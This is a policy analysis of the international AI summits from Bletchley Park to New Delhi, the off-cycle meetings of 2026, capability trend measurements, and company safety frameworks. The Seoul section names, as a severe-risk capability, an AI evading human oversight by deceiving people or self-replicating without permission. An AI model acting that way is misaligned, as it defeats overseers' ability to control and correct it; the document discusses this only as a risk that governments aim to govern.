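# Can AI summit diplomacy keep pace with AI progress?

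## How the summits work and how each host changed them

The AI summits are international meetings where governments, AI companies and researchers discuss how to manage artificial intelligence. The United Kingdom hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Seoul, Paris and New Delhi followed, Geneva is to host the next in June 2027, and the United Arab Emirates plans one for 2028. Each summit so far has ended with at least one non-binding declaration that governments choose whether to sign. Critics argue that declarations agreed many months apart cannot keep up with a technology that changes from month to month. Defenders answer that each meeting builds on the one before, and that the bodies the summits created keep working between meetings. The declarations have changed a good deal from host to host.

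### How a summit produces a text

The summits have no underlying treaty and no permanent secretariat. The host government picks the name, the themes and the guests. Officials from the invited countries then negotiate a draft. According to Worldcrunch, only a few "bracketed" passages remain by the time the leaders arrive, covering points that the negotiators could not agree on and hope the leaders will settle.

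Two documents from the Council of the European Union, where the member states' governments meet, show how early governments can settle a summit declaration's wording. *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records that every member state had approved the Paris text by the evening of 6 February 2025, four days before that summit opened. Only Italy attached a statement, because it wanted more detail before deciding whether to join one of the initiatives in the text. A year later, diplomats had almost finished the New Delhi declaration before the summit met. The revised draft that the Council circulated, *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), is dated 10 February and differs from the final declaration in little more than spelling and grammar. It has the letters A, B and C in place of the endorsing countries' names, which were added at the summit.

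Governments that sign a summit declaration take on no legal duty and face no penalty if they later ignore it. A declaration can also stay open to new signatories, as when New Zealand joined the Bletchley Declaration in October 2024, almost a year after the summit. If a summit leaves a task unfinished, nobody is responsible for finishing it unless the next host puts it on the agenda.

| Summit | Dates | Text | Signatories | US | UK | China |
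|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park | 1–2 November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul (leaders) | 21 May 2024 | Seoul Declaration | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | No |
| Seoul (ministers) | 22 May 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | No |
| Paris | 10–11 February 2025 | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | No | No | Yes |
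| New Delhi | 16–20 February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Bletchley Park: frontier risks

The speed of AI progress, which later became a complaint against the summit series, was a reason for holding the first summit. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, made the case for it in a speech on 26 October 2023. The UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) sums up the argument that better chips and more computing power were driving AI forward at unprecedented speed, and that countries would have to deal with the risks if they wanted the benefits. Participants noted that considerably more powerful models would come out the next year, which left only a narrow window for action.

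About 150 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society attended. They discussed frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the governments' joint statement published by the UK Government, warns that these models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether intentional or not. The governments were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop domestic policies in response, while accepting that approaches might differ by country. The declaration contains no rule or test that a model has to pass. It ends with a promise to meet again in 2024.

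Such wording suited both the United States and China. President Joe Biden had signed an executive order on safe, secure and trustworthy AI two days before the summit, and leading American companies had already made voluntary pledges to the White House, so the declaration required nothing new of the United States. In October 2023 President Xi Jinping had announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, which called for all countries to have an equal right to develop AI, opposed exclusive blocs and favoured a role for the United Nations. The Bletchley signatories promised to work through existing international bodies and to help developing countries build their own AI capacity, and China could read both promises as compatible with its initiative. Sunak defended the invitation to China by arguing that no serious strategy could leave out a leading AI power.

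China agreed only to the declaration. On the second day, a smaller group discussed testing the next generation of models before release. The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries and the EU in this group, along with companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but not China. The same ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' text in Seoul six months later.

Some participants wanted to go much further. The UK Government's summary has a list of ideas for future summits to return to:

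- Several people expected that voluntary commitments would in time need a legal footing.
- One suggestion was that governments should presume a model dangerous until somebody had proved it safe.
- Another was that governments should test models early in training as well as before and after release.
- AI in critical infrastructure, on a further proposal, should have an infallible off-switch.

Governments wrote none of these into the later declarations.

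Before the summit opened, more than a hundred civil society organisations and experts, with the Trades Union Congress among the organisers, told Sunak in an open letter that it was a closed-door event. They said it focused on remote dangers from systems built by the same companies that hoped to shape the rules, while workers and communities already harmed by AI had little say. The UK replied that working on frontier risks did not exclude working on present ones. Participants did call for equally urgent action on bias, disinformation and election interference, and the UK had held sessions with a wider group beforehand. This answers the complaint about subject matter better than the complaint about access, because civil society representatives joined the second day's discussions but only governments and companies were party to the understanding on testing.

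Groups worried about existential risk, the possibility that AI could wipe out or permanently cripple humanity, had got much of what they wanted. A large group of governments, including China's, had put the word "catastrophic" in a joint text. Many safety-minded organisations left enthusiastic, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by Laura Caroli of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

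### Seoul: two texts and a task with a date

South Korea and the UK co-hosted the second summit. Leaders met by video on the first day and ministers met in person on the second, China Daily reported. The hosts kept safety on the agenda and added innovation and inclusivity.

In the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (UK Government, 2024), leaders backed the creation of AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models, and took note of the safety pledges that AI companies made at the same summit. They also committed to "protect and promote democratic values". The Bletchley text, which China had signed, contains no such phrase.

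The ministers were more exact in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), where they described two AI capabilities that could pose a severe risk: giving a terrorist group or other non-state actor meaningful help in making chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or self-replicating without permission. They planned to work out, with companies and researchers, the thresholds at which such risks become severe if nobody reduces them, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit in France. This is the closest the declarations of the four summits come to a defined task with a due date.

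China sent a delegation to the ministers' session but joined neither agreement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024). The most specific text of the series therefore lacked the support of the second-largest AI power. Brazil and Ireland had signed at Bletchley but did not sign the ministerial statement, while Mexico and New Zealand were new signatories.

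### Paris: investment and public-interest AI

France changed the summit's subject and renamed it from the "AI Safety Summit" to the "AI Action Summit". India co-chaired the event, which drew more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries. CSIS observed that President Emmanuel Macron wanted to present AI as an opportunity and attract investment to France; the government announced commitments of more than €109 billion. The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* page listed aims including wider access to AI, a smaller environmental footprint, and global governance that would be "both effective and inclusive".

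The main new project was a platform for public-interest AI, meaning data, models and tools that serve the public and are open for others to build on. Nine countries, including France, Germany, India, Kenya and Nigeria, launched the platform to support this work with money, computing power and technical help. Governments also welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use, run with the International Energy Agency, and agreed on the need for a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs. These are practical steps, but CSIS judged them few for an event called the AI Action Summit.

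The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) covers safety in one short paragraph. The signatories praised Bletchley and Seoul, noted the resulting voluntary commitments and promised to keep addressing the risks AI poses to information integrity. The statement does not mention thresholds for severe risk, although the ministers in Seoul had wanted proposals on them by the time of this summit.

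The Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025) officially lists 58 countries as signatories, about twice as many as at Bletchley. China signed, and its vice premier, Zhang Guoqing, offered to work with others on AI security, according to PYMNTS. The United States and the UK did not sign.

The American position had reversed since Biden left office three weeks earlier. Vice President JD Vance opened by saying that his subject was AI opportunity and that safety had been the title of an earlier conference. In *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, Vance (2025) argued that restricting AI now would favour established companies and hold back one of the most promising technologies in generations. He also attacked European rules on online content and data protection. He was open to "international regulatory regimes" as long as they encouraged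 AI development. The Law Gazette noted that the administration never gave official reasons for refusing to sign the summit statement. CSIS cited reports that the administration disliked the statement's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment.

Britain only partly explained why it did not sign the Paris summit declaration. After answering a question on the subject in the House of Lords, the minister Baroness Twycross wrote in a letter that the UK had agreed with much of the text but found too little "practical clarity on global governance" and too little on the harder questions of national security (Twycross, 2025). The government denied that it was following Washington, and it did sign separate Paris agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity.

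Not everyone found this convincing. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC it was hard to see exactly what the government disagreed with in the statement. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact thought the refusal risked the credibility Britain had won at Bletchley. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* also quotes a supporter, the trade body UKAI, which hoped Britain could still work closely with American partners as a result. Britain's complaint about security has some basis in the texts, since the Bletchley declaration dealt with cyberattacks and biotechnology and the Paris statement did not. Its complaint about governance is weaker, because the Bletchley text was no clearer on how countries would govern AI together.

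Within days the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. But in July 2025 Twycross still wrote of an "ambition to bring forward AI legislation", which would have to fit a broader global approach to AI security.

Paris disappointed the groups that had praised Bletchley. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, urged countries not to sign a statement it considered vague and unambitious. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity". These critics argued that frontier models had become far more capable since 2023 while leaders had become less interested in the dangers. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, instead told delegates that a focus on action was "exactly what we need right now". France could also point to a much wider circle of signatories, but the critics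 had objected to the statement's content. Some European officials were also unsure of the format and told CSIS that they were thinking of asking for no more summits and relying on the UN and other existing bodies.

### New Delhi: nearly everyone signs

India hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026 and focused it on how the Global South (the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America) could obtain and use AI. About 118 countries took part, according to The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* (2026). Jakob Mökander of the Tony Blair Institute told NBC News that India was the country most confidently rejecting the idea that AI is a race between the US and China.

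The declaration follows this plan. It opens with a Sanskrit motto, "welfare for all, happiness of all", and then covers affordable access to AI resources, skills, science, economic growth and energy efficiency. The signatories "take note of" or "recognize" several projects, such as a charter on spreading access to AI and a shared collection of tools and benchmarks for trustworthy systems. The word "voluntary" appears ten times, while "safety", "risk" and "governance" never appear.

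The list of signatories published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has 92 entries: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development. Fortune (2026) reported 88 countries and organisations when the text came out late on Saturday 21 February, a day later than expected, and Brookings, a Washington think tank, gave a slightly higher figure. Late endorsements would explain the difference. The US, the UK, China and Russia are on the list. Nigeria and South Africa, which both signed in Paris, are not, a noticeable gap for a summit devoted to the Global South.

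The United States signed the declaration without returning to Biden's policy. The day before it appeared, Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser who led the delegation, recalled with approval how Vance had moved the conversation in Paris "from safety to opportunity" (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). He also told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (AFP, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026). Brookings noted that he called regulatory and non-regulatory frameworks a necessity, but he meant a national policy that the administration was working out with Congress. Washington could still sign because the declaration sets up no global governance and includes a clause on respect for national sovereignty.

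Britain's signature is harder to reconcile with its ministers' objection a year earlier that the Paris statement had too little on global governance and national security. The New Delhi declaration has less. Its signatories say only that a better understanding of the "potential security aspects" of AI remains important. The declaration, which the UK endorsed in February 2026, has no explicit warnings about AI, although the summit the UK hosted had produced the most explicit ones.

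The New Delhi summit brought the US and China onto one list of signatories for the first time since Bletchley. Fortune found the week strong on investment but thin on binding commitments, and reported mixed feelings among those who had hoped that middle-ranking powers would gain a real say over AI. Civil society groups complained of exclusion, and the signature lists support them in one respect. The fuller published list for the Paris statement includes bodies such as the Center for Democracy and Technology and the European consumer organisation BEUC, whereas India's official list has only countries and two intergovernmental organisations. In India's defence, the signatories endorsed a "multistakeholder approach", though this is a statement of intent. Many developing countries that had no place at Bletchley also took part, but that widened participation among governments rather than civil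 society groups.

### China's parallel track

China has attended all four summits and signed three of the five texts, while also building an international organization of its own. It proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025 at its annual AI conference in Shanghai, as Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025* (2025) reported. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement. They include Russia, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Pakistan, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), and Brazil, Serbia and ten African states, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*. At least seven more, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University (2026).

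Unlike the summit series, the new body has a founding agreement, a membership and a headquarters, in Shanghai. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. This is similar in approach to the initiative Xi announced before Bletchley. Countries that join can stay in the summits, and Brazil, Indonesia and Russia also endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. The signing ceremony took place about a year after China proposed the body, roughly the same interval as between the Paris and New Delhi summits.

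## How far AI advances between summits, and the extra meetings of 2026

The critics' complaint about the AI summits is an example of the pacing problem, the tendency of technology to change faster than the rules meant to govern it. The summits' fixed dates and researchers' estimates of how fast AI improves on at least one measure give a rough idea of how far the technology advances between meetings.

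### Gaps and doublings

That measure is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person. In July 2026, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI estimated that the length of software tasks AI agents can manage doubles every four to seven months, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). The time horizon then grows between summits by a factor of 2 raised to the power of the gap divided by the doubling time. For the 6.6 months between Bletchley and Seoul, a seven-month doubling time gives 2^(6.6 ÷ 7), or about 1.9.

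| From one opening day to the next | Gap in months | Growth if doubling takes 7 months | Growth if doubling takes 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park to Seoul | 6.6 | 1.9 times | 3.1 times |
| Seoul to Paris | 8.7 | 2.4 times | 4.5 times |
| Paris to New Delhi | 12.2 | 3.3 times | 8.3 times |
| New Delhi to Geneva (21 June 2027) | 16.1 | 4.9 times | 16.3 times |

Each gap between summits has been longer than the one before, so even if AI had progressed at a constant rate, each host would have had more change to catch up with than the previous host.

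The measurements come from METR, an American nonprofit that tests frontier models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Researchers pay professionals to do more than a hundred software tasks, run AI agents on the same tasks, and fit a curve that relates an agent's success rate to how long the tasks take humans. The horizon is the human completion time at which the curve crosses a 50% success rate.

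GPT-4, the leading model at the time of the Bletchley summit, had a horizon of about four minutes, as did Claude 3 Opus, one of the leading models when the Seoul summit opened. OpenAI's o1 was among the leaders at the time of Paris. By New Delhi, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, according to Cotra (2026) in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Going from four minutes to 12 hours takes about seven and a half doublings, or one every 3.7 months over the 27.5 months between Bletchley and New Delhi. That is slightly faster than the UN panel's range. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 is wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, but even the lower figure implies a doubling every 4.4 months. The seven-month figure fits the longer record better, since METR (2026) puts the long-run doubling time at 196 days.

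Progress since New Delhi is harder to measure. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its tasks give unreliable results above 16 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure. The last row of the table is therefore a projection that existing tests may not be able to confirm.

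The time horizon is also measured on a narrow set of tasks. They come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they are self-contained, with success criteria that a computer can check. A horizon of two hours does not mean that a model can do whatever a person does in two hours. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on a third of tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for an AI than 2-minute tasks. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

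Results from ordinary work are less impressive. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data from inside two AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task length was 33 times what OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times what Google found. OpenAI's internal figure also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. The table is best read as an estimate for one kind of well-defined task, and what AI does in offices and laboratories has probably changed less than the table suggests.

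### Whether a declaration goes out of date

Summit declarations can stay relevant despite this kind of growth because little in them depends on what particular models can do, though critics infer that they are out of date within months. The Bletchley signatories wrote about frontier AI, a category that changes as the technology advances. Their promise to study the risks together was as relevant to Claude Opus 4.6 as to GPT-4. Defenders of the series add that standing bodies such as the AI safety institutes examine new models as they appear, so leaders do not need to renew their principles every month.

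This is a good defence of the principles, but they have lasted partly because they are so general. A government cannot use them to decide when a model has become too dangerous to release. The severe-risk thresholds that the ministers in Seoul wanted would serve that purpose, but no summit declaration has included any. Because such thresholds would depend on particular capabilities, governments would have to revise them as models and tests changed. The next summit in the series at which governments could agree on thresholds is Geneva, 37 months after Seoul. Over that period, the formula gives growth of between about 40 and 600 times. The critics' case is much stronger for the missing thresholds than for anything the governments did agree on.

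### Other calendars

Other international forums on AI are no faster. The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance is open to all 193 member states, along with companies, researchers and civil society. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that 163 countries sent delegations to the Dialogue's first meeting, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The Dialogue is a place to discuss evidence from the UN's scientific panel, but it does not make rules. In consultations before the meeting, governments were the only group to rank help with building AI capacity first, while most others put safety first. The second session is due in New York in May 2027, a month before the Geneva AI summit. Tanner and colleagues noted that the Dialogue has no mandate to meet after that session.

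The G7 is a much smaller group of seven wealthy democracies, and the EU also takes part. In 2023 the G7 started the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a voluntary code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. Companies can use a common framework to report how they apply the code. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, runs the framework and publishes the reports. An update in May 2026 added data sources, alongside efforts to make more use of the OECD's system for classifying AI incidents.

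This slow, technical work can continue between leaders' meetings, but it depends on political support. When the G7 leaders met at Évian in June 2026, they had lunch with the heads of AI companies and adopted nine declarations. Tanner and colleagues found no reference to the Hiroshima process in the leaders' texts. Neither the G7 leaders nor the UN Dialogue was due to meet again before 2027.

### The extra meetings of autumn 2026

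In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on AI developers to "pace the frontier", meaning to slow development until safety work and independent oversight could catch up. Stokel-Walker reported that Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the idea but offered few details. Soon afterwards, at the UN General Assembly in New York, 135 world leaders raised concerns about AI, compared with three in 2017. Over the next nine weeks governments held several off-cycle meetings (high-level meetings on AI outside the summit series).

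Norway and Finland led the **Call for Control of Frontier AI Models**, which the office of the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, published on 21 September. The signatories want the most advanced models to stay under human control. They ask companies for more transparency, safety tests before release and independent evaluations. They also propose looking into an international oversight mechanism that would set common standards and share information about incidents. Leaders of more than 20 countries, including Germany, Spain, Canada, Australia and South Africa, signed at the launch, as did the president of the European Commission.

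Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* listed the US, China, Japan, France, the UK, India and South Korea as notable non-signatories. The last four had hosted the AI summits. The newspaper cautioned that not signing is different from opposing the principle. By 20 November, the list of signatories had grown to 32 states and the European Commission, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

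The UN Security Council met to discuss AI on 23 September, and Altman was due to brief it on the consequences for international security. Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped create the UN's panel and Dialogue, told Stokel-Walker beforehand that he did not expect the new attention to change much at the UN in the short run. The first chance to review the panel and the Dialogue, and perhaps give them more power, comes in 2027 or 2028.

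**The US-China incident channel.** American and Chinese officials discussed AI alongside trade talks shortly before President Xi Jinping visited Washington (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). On 26 September, after three days of meetings between Xi and President Donald Trump, the two governments announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree*, 2026). They also planned a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Trump remained reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

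This agreement is short but important, because the UN panel estimated that the two countries hold about 90% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and neither had signed the Norwegian and Finnish call. If it works, an incident channel is also less affected by the pacing problem than a declaration, because officials can use it on the day something goes wrong. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue would advance when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen the following week, and that the two sides expected to compare ways of testing models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later the talks had not yet happened, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that neither government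 had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. It remains unclear whether the dialogue met in November as planned.

**The Paris Call.** President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers on 9 November, many of them by video. The declaration they produced, which the French presidency published as the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), is separate from the statement of the Paris summit in February 2025 and is almost entirely about safety. Its signatories make three commitments:

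- They will set up a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, and publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format.
- They accept responsibility according to their role. Developers promise to disclose known risks and to have ways of shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use.
- They will share information about serious incidents and develop early warning systems, and policymakers will offer whistleblowers confidential channels.

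The US, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, although Bessent took part in the discussions. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the Call is too weak, and also notes that it sets no shared risk limits. The wording supports this criticism. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and for handling incidents, the signatories see value in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". There are no deadlines. However, the commitment on shutdown is more concrete than anything in the New Delhi Declaration.

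Counts of the signatories differ. Stanciuc named six countries the day after the meeting: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists those six plus Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK. It lists nine companies to Stanciuc's ten, omitting the Japanese firm Sakana AI. By 20 November the UN counted 17 states and 10 developers. The first lists were probably incomplete, and more governments then joined, as had happened with earlier summit declarations.

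Barbados and the UN hosted a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November, with some 150 participants expected. The organizers planned no negotiated text. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN envoy for digital technologies, argued that many countries cannot test models developed elsewhere or respond when something goes wrong. High-income countries have 500 incident response teams, while low-income countries have six. At the close, Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Participants called for more investment in AI capacity in the Global South and proposed shared regional pools of AI chips.

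Nine weeks separated the Norwegian and Finnish call from Bridgetown. By the UN panel's estimate, task length grew by a factor of 1.2 to 1.4 in that time, far less than between any two summits. Governments can therefore react to AI within weeks when they feel enough pressure, but they did so in smaller groups. After eleven days, 17 states supported the Paris Call, compared with 90 for the New Delhi Declaration, and the US and China made their own arrangement. The fast meetings also relied on earlier, slower ones, since the Paris Call cites the companies' Seoul commitments and the network of AI safety institutes as foundations.

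### Proposals to redesign the series

Researchers at the University of Oxford's Oxford Martin School have proposed giving the summits a secretariat, two tracks of participation and technical meetings. A secretariat would most directly address the missing thresholds, because it could carry a task over from one host to the next. Two tracks could let a smaller group work on frontier risks without shutting other countries out of the summit. Deciding who belongs in the smaller group would be difficult, as China's exclusion from the testing discussions at Bletchley showed.

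The London think tank Chatham House has less faith in large summits. Its *Do AI summits work?* (2026), published during the New Delhi meeting, described an event with too many participants and agendas to make real progress on governance. It recommended smaller expert or regional gatherings, whose solutions governments could test and later bring to a bigger meeting. It also warned that small groups can reproduce existing inequalities of power, and that little will work without Washington and Beijing. The autumn meetings support the recommendation and the warning about Washington and Beijing. The Paris Call was quicker and more specific on frontier AI than the New Delhi Declaration, but it lacked both governments.

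The Swiss hosts of the next summit have adopted a little of each approach. The Geneva summit is on 21 and 22 June 2027 under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust", according to *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), a page from BAKOM, Switzerland's communications office. Fabiola Gianotti, who led the physics laboratory CERN until 2025, is the government's delegate for the summit. A series of "Road to Geneva" events beforehand will be open to governments, companies, researchers and civil society. The organizers say their plans leave room for developments in a fast-moving field. They could use the preparatory events to work on the Paris Call's evaluation framework or Guterres's proposal, whose one-year deadline falls five months after the summit, but they have not committed to either.

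## What companies promised at Seoul, and how that compares with binding law

Governments have never agreed on the point at which an AI model becomes too dangerous to release. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, AI companies promised to set that threshold themselves. Their Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul commitments, are voluntary, but they are far more specific than any of the summits' declarations and include a deadline.

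### What the companies signed

The text has eight numbered paragraphs, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a page in an online archive of AI policy documents, reproduces in full. The first four form a sequence:

1. Companies assess the risks of their frontier models before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
2. They set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless they reduced it. They explain how they chose the thresholds and give examples.
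3. They explain how they will keep risks below the thresholds, for instance by changing a model's behaviour or by protecting its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.
4. They decide in advance what to do if a model reaches a threshold. In the extreme case, they do not develop or deploy the model at all.

In the other four paragraphs, the companies promised to keep investing in this work, set clear internal responsibilities, be transparent with the public, and explain how outsiders take part. Each company also promised to publish a safety framework, a policy setting out how it does all this, by the Paris summit in February 2025.

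The companies kept a good deal of freedom. They choose the thresholds, with input from their home governments "as appropriate", and they may change their approach if they publicly explain why. Nobody checks whether they comply. However, one useful provision is that it should be possible to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold.

Sixteen companies signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024. Nine were American (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI). The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu AI from China. Zhipu made more specific promises than the Chinese government, which joined neither of the Seoul texts. Magic, NVIDIA and the Chinese firms 01.AI and MiniMax joined later, but two leading Chinese developers,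 DeepSeek and Alibaba, never signed. The UK government last added companies to its page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened.

### Who published a framework

At most eleven of the 20 signatories had a finished framework by the February 2025 deadline. Twelve had one by December 2025, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, but one of them, xAI, had only a draft at the deadline and released its final version in August.

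*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points out that the other eight include all three Chinese signatories. IBM summarised its existing governance practices and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, but METR counts neither as a framework for severe risks. Mistral and Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.ai, had still published no framework in mid-2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

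### What the frameworks contain

A company can publish a framework that leaves out most of what it promised in Seoul. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) finds that nine of the twelve documents set capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting deployment and eight do so for halting development. Only six contain all three: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. By that count, fewer than a third of the signatories had put the core of the Seoul commitments in writing.

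*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the same twelve companies in more detail. The researchers work at SaferAI, a group that rates AI companies' risk management. They drew up 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored every framework from 0 to 100% on each. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

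Anthropic scored highest with 34%, OpenAI scored 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 51%, so most companies could have scored much higher using only existing practices.

The frameworks are weakest where the Seoul text is most demanding. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining, in terms an outsider could check, how much risk they would accept. They tend to use words like "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them. The median score for measures against losing control of an AI system was 6%. However, nine companies scored at least 50% for describing who decides whether a model goes ahead and on what basis.

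These are strict standards for a young field, and Stelling and colleagues describe their benchmark as aspirational. They assessed only documents, so a company with good practices but little documentation would score badly. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which ranked third.

The Future of Life Institute's index, published in July 2026, is newer and broader. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. For safety frameworks, Anthropic received a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C− and xAI a D. The institute campaigns on extreme risks from AI, and its reviewers could weight the indicators as they chose. Still, the index ranks the top companies in the same order as SaferAI did, and its reviewers also complained that thresholds were rarely quantitative.

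### Two disputed releases

It is harder to establish whether companies do what they have written down. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without publishing details of its safety testing. Fortune (2025) reported that in April a Google spokesperson did not answer questions about whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model, although Google had given the British institute earlier Gemini models.

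In August, 60 British parliamentarians, among them the former defence secretary Des Browne, accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments. Their open letter, published by the campaign group PauseAI UK (2025), cites paragraph VIII of the commitments, on the role of outsiders. The signatories told Google that the release "sets a dangerous precedent", according to TIME. Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling the commitments and that outside testers, including the UK institute, had checked the model.

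The parliamentarians had a good case on transparency, but a breach is hard to prove. Paragraph VIII requires companies to explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part in assessing risks, and Google had not done so when it released the model. Google did publish a safety report later (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*), and the Seoul text sets no deadline for reporting on a new model. A company can therefore release a model before reporting on it and still claim to have kept its commitment.

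xAI's case is more troubling because the company dropped its thresholds. Stelling and colleagues found that xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer reports test results, although xAI had promised in its framework to share them. Grok 4 scored above the thresholds for cyberattack tests in the company's February draft, and xAI left those thresholds out of the final framework it published in August.

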